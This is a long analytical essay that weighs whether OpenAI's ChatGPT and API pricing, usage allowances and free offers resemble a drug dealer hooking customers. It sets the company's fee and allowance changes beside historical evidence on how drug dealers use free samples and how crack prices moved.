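An accuser could answer that the cuts are a new round of introductory pricing. Franzen asked OpenAI roughly this, and a spokesperson replied that the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna were permanent, not promotional. That promise gives limited assurance because OpenAI replaces its models quickly, having released both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol within eight weeks. However, it kept both at $2 and $10, when it could have charged more for a better model as it had in the spring.

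### Prices with an end date

Some API prices really are introductory, and the companies say so:

| Model or service | Temporary price (input, output) | Ends | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4, $20 | 30 November 2026 | Unclear ($5, $30 before the offer) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast | $24, $120 | 28 February 2027 | $48, $240 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Ultrafast | $6, $30 | 28 February 2027 | $12, $60 |
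| Google's Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | $0.75, $3.75 | 31 December 2026 | $1.50, $7.50 |

OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 Sol offer as a cut of "over 20%" for three months. Input became 20% cheaper and output 33% cheaper, which reduced the cost of the job in the table by 27%. On the forum, one developer asked what would happen after the three months. Another replied that the old price would logically return, but that OpenAI might extend the offer or have a new model by then.

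OpenAI first guaranteed the GPT-5.6 Sol offer until 21 November, then extended it to the end of the month. It does not appear to have announced a price for December. If the old price returned, a company that had built something on the model during the offer would have seen the price of the job rise from $8 back to $11, an increase of 37.5%. It could instead have moved to GPT-6.2 Sol and paid $4, after testing whether the newer model behaved as its customers expected.

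Ultrafast, a premium service for customers who need answers quickly, is closer to what the accusers describe. For the GPT-6.2 models, it costs three times the standard rate until 28 February 2027 and six times from 1 March. The job on GPT-6.2 Astra will then go from $48 to $96, with no change in the model. A start-up that designs a product around that speed over the winter may have no equally fast alternative when the price doubles.

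OpenAI already charges six times the standard rate for the same service on GPT-6 Astra, so the current price on the newer models is a half-price offer. OpenAI also published the offer's end date and the price after that, as Google did for Gemini Flash, so customers can work out in advance whether they will still want the service in March.

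## Whether subscribers now get less for their money

OpenAI does not appear to have raised the US fee for any ChatGPT plan since launching it. But in September 2026 it announced that it would halve the amount of work its $200 subscribers could give its agents. It dropped the cut a month later, after protests. Most subscribers probably get more for their money than they did a year ago, because the models have improved so much. Heavy users of the $20 plan have the best reason to disagree.

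### The fees

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free service in November 2022 and has since added five paid plans for individuals in the US, three of them in 2026.

| Plan | Monthly fee in the US | US launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | November 2022 |
| Go | $8 | January 2026 |
| Plus | $20 | February 2023 |
| Pro 100 | $100 | April 2026 |
| Pro 200 | $200 | December 2024 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | September 2026 |

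At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, a help page, listed the three Pro fees shown here. In the middle of the year OpenAI gave the Plus fee as $20, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record no change to it in September or October. The evidence for Go is older: Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026) had it at $8 in April. (Prices in general have risen since 2023, so in real terms Plus has become slightly cheaper.)

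Adding a more expensive plan does not by itself make existing subscribers worse off, but it gives OpenAI an upgrade to sell them. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched the $100 plan, it changed Plus so that subscribers could use the coding agent Codex in more sessions over a week but for less time on any one day. OpenAI recommended the $100 plan for heavier daily use.

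The $100 plan also began with an introductory offer. Until 31 May, it allowed up to ten times as much Codex use as Plus. The normal limit, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, was five times as much. If the offer ended on schedule, a programmer who joined in April lost half of the introductory limit in June and still paid $100. OpenAI had published the end date, so customers could plan for the change.

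### How a fixed fee can hide a price rise

Codex and Work, a tool that carries out longer office tasks, share one usage limit, which OpenAI calls an allowance. Different tasks use up different amounts of it. If F is the monthly fee, A is the allowance, d is the amount of allowance that one task uses and n is the number of tasks a subscriber wants done, then

price per task = F ÷ (the smaller of n and A ÷ d).

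Suppose a $200 plan includes 1,000 units and each task uses one. A heavy user does as many tasks as the plan allows, and a light user does 300.

| Change | Tasks the plan permits | Heavy user's price per task | Light user's price per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $0.20 | $0.67 |
| OpenAI halves the allowance | 500 | $0.40 | $0.67 |
| Each task uses twice as much | 500 | $0.40 | $0.67 |
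| OpenAI halves the allowance, and each task uses half as much | 1,000 | $0.20 | $0.67 |

Halving the allowance therefore doubles the effective price for the heavy user but doesn't affect the light user. A more efficient model can offset the cut, as in the last row. If the allowance stays the same, it can leave the heavy user better off.

Subscribers partly control how fast they use up their allowance. OpenAI's Fast mode uses 2.5 times as much of it as the standard speed, and Ultrafast on GPT-6 Astra uses eight times as much. A subscriber on the $500 plan who chose to run Astra only at Ultrafast would get an eighth of the work that the plan could otherwise do.

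Light users notice a decline in quality more than a tighter limit. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced the voice model on the Go plan with a smaller version, available for up to three hours a day. Plus subscribers kept the full model for three hours a day, but were no longer switched to the smaller one when that time ran out. In October OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers that one of the default settings in Work might now use GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Sol has been the more expensive model. The change may not have affected the answers, and subscribers could still choose Sol, but many people never change their settings.

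### The attempt to halve the $200 plan

OpenAI had temporarily stopped selling the $200 plan to new customers. On 29 September, at its developer conference, it brought the plan back with a smaller allowance and launched the $500 plan. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported that from 30 October existing $200 subscribers would get half their current Work and Codex usage for the same fee.

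An October version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* said the allowance was lowered "to reflect our increasingly efficient models". This is the last row of the table above, and it was a fair description for some subscribers. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol, with an API price of $4 for the job in the previous section, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary price of $11. If the allowance runs down in proportion to API prices, a subscriber who switched to GPT-6 Sol could do 2.75 times as many such jobs as before with the full allowance, and nearly 1.4 times as many with half of it.

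OpenAI doesn't publish exactly how usage allowances relate to token prices, but its estimates for Plus suggest that the two are closely related. In *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, OpenAI puts a five-hour allowance at 15–150 messages with GPT-6 Sol or 350–3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. Luna therefore allows 20 to 23 times as many messages, and its tokens cost a twentieth as much.

The explanation was much weaker for programmers who wanted the best model. Artificial Analysis had found that GPT-6 Astra cost about as much per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol, so these subscribers would have received about half as much work, of slightly better quality.

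#### Who received what

On 29 October, the day before the cut, Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, announced a change of plan on X. He wrote that OpenAI was "doubling all usage limits" for the three Pro plans, but also that usage on the $200 plan would "stay the same". In *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, McNeal (2026) quoted both statements and reported that OpenAI was doubling the limits on all three plans.

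OpenAI's help page resolves the contradiction. By late October there were two kinds of $200 subscriber, and OpenAI doubled the allowance only for the kind that had the smaller one. With the old allowance set at 100, they received:

| $200 subscriber | During October | Planned from 30 October | Actual, from 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an active subscription at any point from 22 September to 10 a.m. Pacific time on 29 September | 100 | 50 | 100 |
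| Joined later, without such a subscription | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Joined on or after 29 October | – | 50 | 100 |

Long-standing subscribers therefore kept the same allowance. People who joined in October had half that allowance for up to a month and then received all of it, so they were the only existing $200 subscribers for whom the "doubling" was an actual increase.

Subscribers to the $100 and $500 plans got twice as much as before, and so, according to Sottiaux, did companies with Premium seats on the Business plan. The Plus plan did not change.

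The multiples that OpenAI published in the spring help to show what the company was trying to do. It then gave the $100 plan five times the Codex limits of Plus and the $200 plan 20 times. SemiAnalysis's test in June fits the second figure, since it got $700 of tokens from Plus and $14,000 from the $200 plan. If the multiples still held in September, each $20 of the fee bought this much, compared with Plus:

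| Plan | Before | Under the planned cut | After 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, $20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pro 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pro 200 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The cut would have removed a bulk discount and put all three plans on the same rate. Instead, OpenAI extended the discount to the $100 plan, so Plus subscribers pay the most per unit of work.

#### What the reversal says about lock-in

This episode gives the accusation some support. Its third premise includes giving users less for the same money. OpenAI announced such a change, with a month's notice, on the day it introduced a plan costing two and a half times as much, and it did not rule out trying again.

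However, the cut differed from introductory pricing in who got the better terms. In the two-period model, a company offers its best terms to newcomers and its worst to customers who find it hard to leave. OpenAI instead gave new $200 subscribers the smaller allowance at once and let existing ones keep the larger allowance for another month.

The plan would also have remained a bargain for its heaviest users. At SemiAnalysis's assumed margin, a fully used $200 plan cost OpenAI $3,500 a month in June, so halving the allowance would have reduced this to $1,750. OpenAI would still have been losing money on these subscribers, which makes the cut look more like an attempt to limit a loss than to profit from people who couldn't leave.

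OpenAI also backed down from the cut after subscribers complained. If it had been confident that its customers were stuck, it could have ignored them. Anthropic sells plans at $20, $100 and $200, as MacRumors pointed out in April, so an angry subscriber could find a rival at the same price in minutes. However, OpenAI has not published how many people cancelled or threatened to, and it may have found enough spare computing power during October to make the cut unnecessary.

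By the end of November, the $200 plan was better than it had been before the announcement. In mid-November, the $500 plan was the only Pro plan that included Ultrafast. OpenAI then added Ultrafast to the $200 plan for GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex, within the existing allowance.

### The five-hour limit on Plus

Subscribers on the $20 plan had a setback that drew less attention but has lasted. OpenAI used to cap their use of Work and Codex over any five hours, as well as over a week. It removed the five-hour limit after releasing GPT-5.6 in July, then restored it on 25 August. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported that Pro subscribers were exempt, although Sottiaux suggested the limit might return for them within a couple of months. On 29 September OpenAI promised not to bring it back on the $200 plan, and in early December no Pro plan had it.

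A five-hour limit can stop people from using all of their weekly allowance, even though it doesn't reduce that allowance. If each five-hour window allows a fifth of the weekly total, somebody who does a little work every evening can use everything they have paid for, while somebody who builds an app only on Saturdays, from nine to five, fits in two windows and can use only two fifths.

Sottiaux gave two reasons for restoring the limit. It would help OpenAI manage its computing power, and it would help casual users who accidentally used up a week's allowance and didn't understand why ChatGPT had stopped working. The first reason is believable, since a limit on each window spreads demand over the week. The second would justify a warning, or a limit that people could switch off.

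The limit is tightest for the best model. OpenAI estimates that Plus covers between 5 and 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in a five-hour window, depending on the task. A subscriber who runs out can wait, move to a more expensive plan, buy credits for further use or, in some countries, buy an instant reset. OpenAI lifted the limit in July and put it back in August, and charging people to get round it is probably the closest that ChatGPT's ordinary plans come to what the accusers describe. However, the August change brought back a restriction that subscribers had lived with before July.

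### The November changes

#### One allowance for chatting and working

Until late November, chatting with ChatGPT and giving it work drew on separate allowances. On 24 November, OpenAI began testing a combined allowance with a small group of Pro subscribers. Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that the change would reach the Plus, Pro and Business plans in December. OpenAI will measure use in tokens instead of messages, so a long or difficult conversation will use more of the allowance than a short, simple one. Answers from the Instant setting won't count toward the limit.

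Whether this is a cut depends on the size of the new allowance, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Suppose a plan used to allow 40 units of chat and 60 of work each week. One subscriber uses all of both, while another uses only 10 units of chat but runs out of units for work.

| Combined allowance | Subscriber who used 40 + 60 | Subscriber who used 10 + 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No change | Can do 30 more units of work |
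| 80 | Loses 20 units | Can do 10 more units of work |
| 60 | Loses 40 units | Loses 10 units |

If OpenAI had simply added the two allowances together, nobody could run out sooner and many people would gain. But *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch that most subscribers shouldn't be affected and conceded that a small fraction of the heaviest users might be. This implies that either the combined allowance is smaller than the old ones put together, or counting tokens uses up heavy users' allowance faster than counting messages did. Either would be a price rise for those users, though perhaps a small one.

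As of 5 December, OpenAI's guide to using GPT-6 Astra still described the message limits for GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra that Pro subscribers use for chat, as separate from the allowance for Work and Codex. Many subscribers may not have had the new system yet.

#### A correction in OpenAI's favour

In the same week, Codex users noticed that their allowances were running down faster. OpenAI had sent them an email headed "An update to Codex usage". *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it had been deducting too little from allowances for some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and had corrected the mistake.

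OpenAI released both models on 17 November, and Gupta's article appeared by 25 November, so subscribers benefited from the error for about a week at most. Removing it restored what OpenAI had meant to sell them. This would be a price rise that supports the accusation only if the error was deliberate, and nothing suggests it was.

But the email gave no figures, so subscribers couldn't check the correction. If OpenAI had been undercounting by 20%, an allowance that used to last five days would now last four. If it had been undercounting by half, the same allowance would last two and a half. The settings page shows the percentage of the allowance left, but subscribers can't learn much from it because OpenAI doesn't disclose the total.

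This secrecy is a better reason to complain than most of those in Tangermann's article. He warned in June that OpenAI might replace subscriptions with token-based billing. OpenAI has since combined the two, with a flat fee that covers a certain number of tokens and credits for people who want more. Unlike an electricity customer on a similar tariff, a ChatGPT subscriber doesn't know how much the flat fee covers, so OpenAI could reduce the amount by a few per cent without anyone outside the company being able to prove it. Tests like SemiAnalysis's could detect a large cut, but they are expensive and go out of date within weeks.

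### What the same fee buys now

What subscribers get for their money depends on the models as well as the usage limits, and the models have changed. In October 2026 OpenAI moved ordinary chat on Plus, Pro and Business to GPT-6 Sol, and on the free and Go plans to GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI says Luna's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, already performed about as well as the leading models of a year earlier. Free users can therefore now use a model that would have been among the best available in the summer of 2025.

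OpenAI has also kept adding features at no extra charge. In August it gave free users up to three scheduled tasks, and in October it gave those in the US a tool for tracking their finances. But a subscriber who uses ChatGPT only to correct emails gains little from a better model or a finance tool, and may have been happy with the 2024 version.

OpenAI does keep its strongest models for those who pay more. Plus subscribers can use Astra in Work and Codex, but using it in chat requires a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan. The $500 plan is the only individual plan with Ultrafast for Astra. Whether this makes Plus worse depends on the comparison. In 2023, $20 bought the best version of ChatGPT available to individuals. It no longer does, but GPT-6 Sol is far better than anything OpenAI sold in 2023.

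OpenAI makes money from free users through advertising, which it announced in January 2026 after more than three years without any in ChatGPT. Fritz AI's table from April shows advertisements on the free and Go plans in the US, but not on Plus or Pro. Sacra's estimate of $1 billion in annualised advertising revenue, divided among PitchBook's 910 million free users, comes to about $1.10 each per year. The figure is higher for people who see the advertisements, because OpenAI doesn't show them everywhere. The amount is still very small, and users who dislike the advertisements can switch to a competitor without having lost any money.

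Go subscribers have a stronger objection because they pay $8 a month and still see advertisements. But OpenAI announced Go's US launch and its advertising plans together, so American subscribers knew to expect advertisements when they signed up.

### Free for a limited time

The accusation is that OpenAI gives people something free and charges them once they depend on it. ChatGPT's ordinary free version doesn't fit this well, because it has been free for four years. Offers with an end date fit much better, and OpenAI has made several. In August 2025 it offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year. That November it began giving people in India a free year of Go, which led Tarun Pathak to talk about getting users "hooked", and gave American schoolteachers free access until June 2027.

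The first year of the federal offer ended in August 2026, and the earliest Indian subscribers' first year ended in November. How many users stayed, and what they paid, would be better evidence on the accusation than OpenAI's price list. OpenAI's release notes for September and October don't mention any of the three offers, though the company may have announced renewals or new prices elsewhere.

A free year can pay for itself even if most people leave. Suppose it costs OpenAI $12 per person, and that for two years, each person who stays brings in $3 a month more than they cost. That comes to $72, which covers the free year for six people, so OpenAI breaks even if one in six stays. Everybody could look up the fee before signing up. This would be a successful free sample, and it would start to resemble the accusation only if OpenAI raised the fee for the people who stayed, or if they kept paying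 because they had forgotten to cancel.

A government agency, like a large company, could face high switching costs by the end of a one-year offer, whereas a student in Delhi who doesn't want to pay can open Gemini the same afternoon. But an agency negotiates its contracts, and its officials can anticipate the end of the offer.

OpenAI was still making offers like these in October 2026, when it began accepting applications for the Rosalind Academic Plan. Approved laboratories at American universities can receive up to 30 Business seats free for up to 12 months. If a laboratory kept all 30 seats afterward, it would owe $7,200 a year at the monthly price of $20 per seat that Fritz AI listed in April. Keelan Powell used scientists like these as an example of customers who stay as paying subscribers.

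OpenAI has let people start relying on "dots", the always-on agents it launched on 29 September, before telling them what the agents will cost. Unlike the laboratories, these users can't estimate their future bill. For the first month, a dot's work didn't count towards eligible subscribers' allowances, and OpenAI said it would announce the terms for each plan afterwards. A month later, Sottiaux extended the free use "for now". A dot is meant to take on continuing work and connect to its owner's apps, so it becomes harder to give up the longer someone has it.

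## Whether the comparison with a drug dealer is fair

The comparison is wrong about most drug dealers and, on present evidence, unfair to OpenAI. Dealers seem to give free drugs mainly to customers they already have, and the price of crack fell as its use spread. OpenAI did tell investors in 2024 that it expected to more than double the fee for ChatGPT Plus. That shows a plan to charge more, but there is very little evidence that OpenAI planned to make people dependent first.

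### What dealers do with free drugs

Ladegaard (2018), in *Instantly Hooked*, traces the story that drug dealers give away the first dose to the 1920s, when both the New York Times and a leading work on opium addiction described it as common practice. Police officers and newspapers still repeat it. In a 2010 report for the UK Drug Policy Commission, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Stigmatization*, Charlie Lloyd described the dealer who offers free drugs at the school gates as a myth.

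Coomber (2003), in *There's No Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, questioned 21 imprisoned dealers and 60 opiate users in London and elsewhere in the UK about when dealers gave drugs away or let customers pay later. Dealers gave free drugs mainly to customers they already knew and trusted, to keep their business. They gave credit to reliable payers and didn't use it to trap people, and both dealers and users were cautious about it. Raves were a partial exception, because sellers there might make offers to strangers.

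This makes commercial sense, because a stranger who takes a free dose may never come back, may buy the next one from somebody else, or may be a police officer. Coomber's sample was small, and dealers may want to look better than they are, but the users had less reason to protect them.

Ladegaard found better evidence for the saying online. He followed a large online drug market for 305 days in 2014 and 2015, and found sellers giving away samples of every major type of drug. The samples increased sales of prescription drugs and opioid painkillers. But he also read 175 forum discussions about samples and found that sellers preferred to give them to people known for writing good reviews, which suggests they were trying to get publicity more than to hook beginners. The extra sales may also have come from existing users who switched suppliers, since anyone browsing the site had gone looking for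 drugs.

OpenAI gives ChatGPT away to hundreds of millions of strangers, so in this respect it resembles the dealer in the saying more than most real dealers do. It can afford this because each free user costs it a few dollars a year.

### What happened to the price of crack

If the saying were right, crack should have been cheap while its use was spreading and expensive afterwards. Nobody could count crack users directly, so *Measuring the Impact of Crack Cocaine* (Fryer, Heaton and colleagues, 2005) combined cocaine arrests, emergency-room visits, deaths, drug busts and newspaper reports into one index. The index rose sharply from 1985, peaked in 1989 and then declined slowly to 60–75% of its peak in 2000. The published version, *Measuring Crack Cocaine and Its Impact* (2013), likewise found that crack remained common through the 1990s.

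*The Price and Purity of Illicit Drugs* (Fries, Anthony and colleagues, 2008) estimates the prices below from unvalidated records of the DEA, the American drug enforcement agency. Prices are per pure gram, in 2007 dollars. The retail price is for purchases of up to a gram, and the bulk price is for purchases of more than 15 grams.

| Year | Retail price | Bulk price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $419 | $134 | $285 |
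| 1989 | $245 | $72 | $173 |
| 1990 | $296 | $105 | $191 |
| 1995 | $213 | $64 | $149 |
| 1999 | $237 | $64 | $173 |
| 2007 | $166 | $46 | $120 |

The retail price fell by 41% between 1986 and 1989, while crack was spreading, and by 2007 it had fallen by 60%. Dealers did dilute the drug, which is their equivalent of tightening a usage limit. The purity of small purchases dropped from about 85% in 1986 to 67% in 2001, but these prices already account for the dilution.

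The gap between the two prices is a rough guide to what street sellers earned for their work and the risk of arrest. It shrank, so sellers don't seem to have earned more from each gram as their customers became dependent. The best support for the saying comes from the late 1990s, when the gap widened from $149 to $173, though it was still no wider than in 1989. By then, Fryer and colleagues suggest, a small, ageing group of addicts may have accounted for much of the use.

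The jump in 1990 probably had another cause. *The Price and Purity of Illicit Drugs* (Caulkins, Pacula and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report in the same series, found that powder cocaine and larger quantities of heroin also became much more expensive that year, which points to a supply problem. Kuziemko and Levitt estimated that tougher punishment since 1985 had made cocaine 10–15% more expensive than it would otherwise have been, though retail prices still fell.

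National averages can hide large differences between cities. Caulkins and colleagues found that between 1986 and 1987 the price of crack fell by 32% in Washington and rose by 67% in New York. Some dealers may well have charged their regulars more. But Fryer and colleagues point out that people often sold crack in open-air markets to buyers they didn't know, and a seller in such a market can't easily tell which buyers are addicted or stop them from going to another seller.

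Selling cocaine in smaller packages opened the market. A purchase of powder cocaine used to cost hundreds of dollars, whereas a piece of crack cost $10, and dealers charged for the first purchase too.

Tangermann could correctly reply that readers understand the saying whether or not real dealers behave that way. But that doesn't settle whether OpenAI behaves like the dealer in the saying.

### The plan for a $44 subscription

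The best evidence that OpenAI planned to charge more is a set of documents it showed to potential investors in 2024. The New York Times saw them, and Ma (2024) summarised the newspaper's report for Fortune in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*. OpenAI expected to raise the $20 fee to $22 by the end of that year and to $44 within five years. The Times wrote that the company would "aggressively raise" the fee (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI declined to comment to the Times.

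OpenAI never made the first increase, and Plus still costs $20. To reach $44 by September 2029, it would now have to raise the fee by about a third every year.

OpenAI showed investors these figures while it was trying to raise $7 billion, so it had a reason to make its future revenue look large. It forecast that revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2029. About 10 million people were paying $20 a month at the time, and charging each of them $24 more a month would add only $2.9 billion a year. With 100 million subscribers, the same increase would add nearly $29 billion. The higher fee therefore mattered to the plan, but most of the growth had to come from new customers and new products.

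These documents are good evidence that OpenAI intended to charge more, but poor evidence that it intended to create dependence first. Neither Ma's summary nor the passage Willison quotes mentions anything like a decision to hold the fee down until people couldn't leave, or an estimate of how many would be stuck by a certain date. The first increase was also due within about three months, regardless of how dependent anyone had become. And OpenAI does not seem to have planned its early losses on the $200 subscription.

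#### Cheaper AI and a bigger bill

Altman has said publicly that he wants AI to become abundant and cheap. Both this and what OpenAI told investors could be true, because he was talking about the price of AI and the documents were about a monthly fee. If the price of a token fell by 80% and a subscriber used ten times as many, the bill would double. OpenAI could then charge $40 for what used to be a $20 plan and correctly say that AI had become cheaper. The subscriber would still pay $20 more a month, and might not have wanted the extra tokens.

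OpenAI's record since 2024 fits Altman's statements better than it fits the $44 plan, at least for subscriptions and the cheaper API models. But saying it wants low prices doesn't commit the company to keeping them low. A promise to keep the Plus fee at $20 until a specific date would be much stronger evidence.

#### Pressure from shareholders

A stock-market listing, which OpenAI has put off until at least 2027, could change the company's priorities. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion. If each of its roughly 100 million paying users paid $24 a month more and none left, it would bring in another $7.2 billion a quarter, two thirds of that loss. In reality many would leave, and some are on cheaper plans whose prices could hardly be raised that much. Shareholders might still like the idea of raising prices because of the potential revenue.

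Shareholders can also tolerate years of losses if a company is growing quickly. A price increase that drove subscribers to Google or Anthropic could hurt the share price more than it helped. Even if new shareholders did demand an increase, that would be weak evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2022, when it first offered ChatGPT for free.

### When a higher price becomes a wrong

Calling OpenAI a dealer makes a moral claim, and a rising price isn't enough to support it. The argument needs something like these steps:

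1. The seller knows that the product makes people dependent.
2. The seller hides the price they will have to pay later.
3. The buyer ends up worse off as a result.
4. The seller has therefore wronged the buyer.

Other businesses meet some of these conditions:

| Case | Knows that people become dependent | Hides the later price | Leaves the buyer worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer in the saying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
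| Cigarettes | Yes | No | Yes, often fatally |
| Gym with a cheap first month | Not really, but may count on people forgetting to cancel | No, if the contract states it | Mainly people who pay and don't go |
| Early subsidised Uber rides | Probably expected a habit | Left later fares open | Mainly people who gave up another way to travel |
| OpenAI | Yes, for some users | Partly | A minority |

Cigarettes fail the second step, because their price is on display in the shop, yet many people condemn the companies that sell them. They object that the product is addictive and kills its customers, and a cigarette company that never raised its prices would be no better. The addiction and violence associated with crack didn't depend on an introductory offer either. Fryer and colleagues associate crack's rise between 1984 and 1989 with a doubling of the rate at which Black boys aged 14 to 17 were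 killed, though they warn that this is a correlation. They attribute the drug's greatest social harms to violence connected with its prohibition. Comparing OpenAI's pricing to crack makes the accusation sound serious by bringing in harms that have nothing to do with pricing.

A gym, by contrast, can mislead people with its pricing without addicting them. Suppose the first month costs $10 and every later month costs $50. If the contract states both prices clearly, the customer has little to complain about. If the second price appears only in the small print, or cancelling requires a letter and a month's notice, the gym has treated its customers badly. But this is an ordinary consumer complaint, and clearer contracts would resolve most of it.

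Uber is the closest of the three to OpenAI. Passengers could see the fare before each ride but not what the same ride would cost in two years. Someone who occasionally took a cheap ride home simply gained at the expense of Uber's investors. But suppose a commuter sold her car because the ride to work cost $8, and the fare then rose to $16. She made an expensive decision based on a temporary price, and Uber was better placed than she was to know it was temporary.

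#### The three conditions applied to OpenAI

OpenAI knows that some of its users become dependent, because it has helped run studies of this and has published an estimate of how many become emotionally attached. A company can know about such a risk without wanting it, just as a pub can know that some of its customers will become alcoholics. But knowing about the risk does give OpenAI a duty to limit the harm.

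OpenAI's record is most mixed on the second step. It publishes its current fees and the end dates of most of its offers, and it can't hide a price it hasn't yet chosen. But in 2024 it showed investors a price it had in mind without telling subscribers, who learned of it from a newspaper. It has also let people come to rely on its "dots" agents without saying what they will cost. This matters because people can act on advance warning of a price, as smokers do with tax increases. Someone who expects to pay $44 might be more careful to keep an account with a rival or to keep doing some of the work without AI.

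On the third step, most users seem to benefit. Compulsive users may not, but their harm comes from using ChatGPT too much and would occur at any price. A higher price might even help some of them stop. Pricing is mainly a risk to people who have a good reason to use AI and have arranged their work around it.

### The case for the comparison

The comparison is easier to defend as a claim about institutions than as a claim about addiction. Suppose a small publisher pays three translators $5,000 a month each, then replaces them with an AI service that costs $1,000 a month, and the translators find other jobs. If every AI company later raises its price to $10,000 a month, the publisher will be furious but will still pay less than the $15,000 it used to spend. But if hiring and training new translators would cost $24,000, or $2,000 a month spread over a year, the AI companies could charge almost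 $17,000 a month before the publisher went back to translators. The publisher would then be paying nearly $2,000 a month more than if it had never switched.

The publisher's real loss could be larger. It may have cut its book prices or signed long contracts on the assumption that translation would stay cheap, and good translators may have left the profession. A school or hospital might face the same problem with much more at stake, and the pupils or patients who suffered would have had no say in the original decision.

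Having several suppliers doesn't protect the publisher if they all raise their prices together, which could happen without a conspiracy. Several AI companies have been selling some services below cost, and if investors lost patience with all of them in the same year, prices could rise across the industry. This is close to what the drug comparison gets right, that a service can be cheap and easy to start using but slow and expensive to leave. OpenAI encourages customers to start but has not promised them a price for the years when they will depend on it.

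Customers' dependence on OpenAI is a serious worry, but it doesn't require anyone at the company to have bad intentions, so it doesn't make OpenAI a drug dealer. An electricity company also sells something its customers can't easily do without, and the usual remedies are competition, long contracts or price regulation.

### The case against it

The publisher's problem disappears if one decent rival keeps charging $1,000. There are many such rivals now, including open models like the one Lindy moved to, which OpenAI can't make more expensive or take back. The publisher would be trapped only if computing became much more expensive, or if the open models fell so far behind that they could no longer do work they can do today.

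OpenAI also publishes its prices, unlike a drug dealer. Customers can compare them with a competitor's in a few minutes, and a large customer can ask for a contract that fixes the price for several years. One exception is that OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of ChatGPT's usage allowances, but a subscriber who suspects that the allowance has shrunk can cancel at the end of the month.

The product is also useful to most of the people who buy it. Somebody who has paid $20 a month for two years has spent $480 and may have saved several hundred hours of work. Unlike most former crack users, she would keep what she had gained if the fee rose to $44 and she cancelled, though she might have lost some skills through disuse.

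Finally, subscribers can leave, and OpenAI's retreat over the $200 plan suggests that it knows this.
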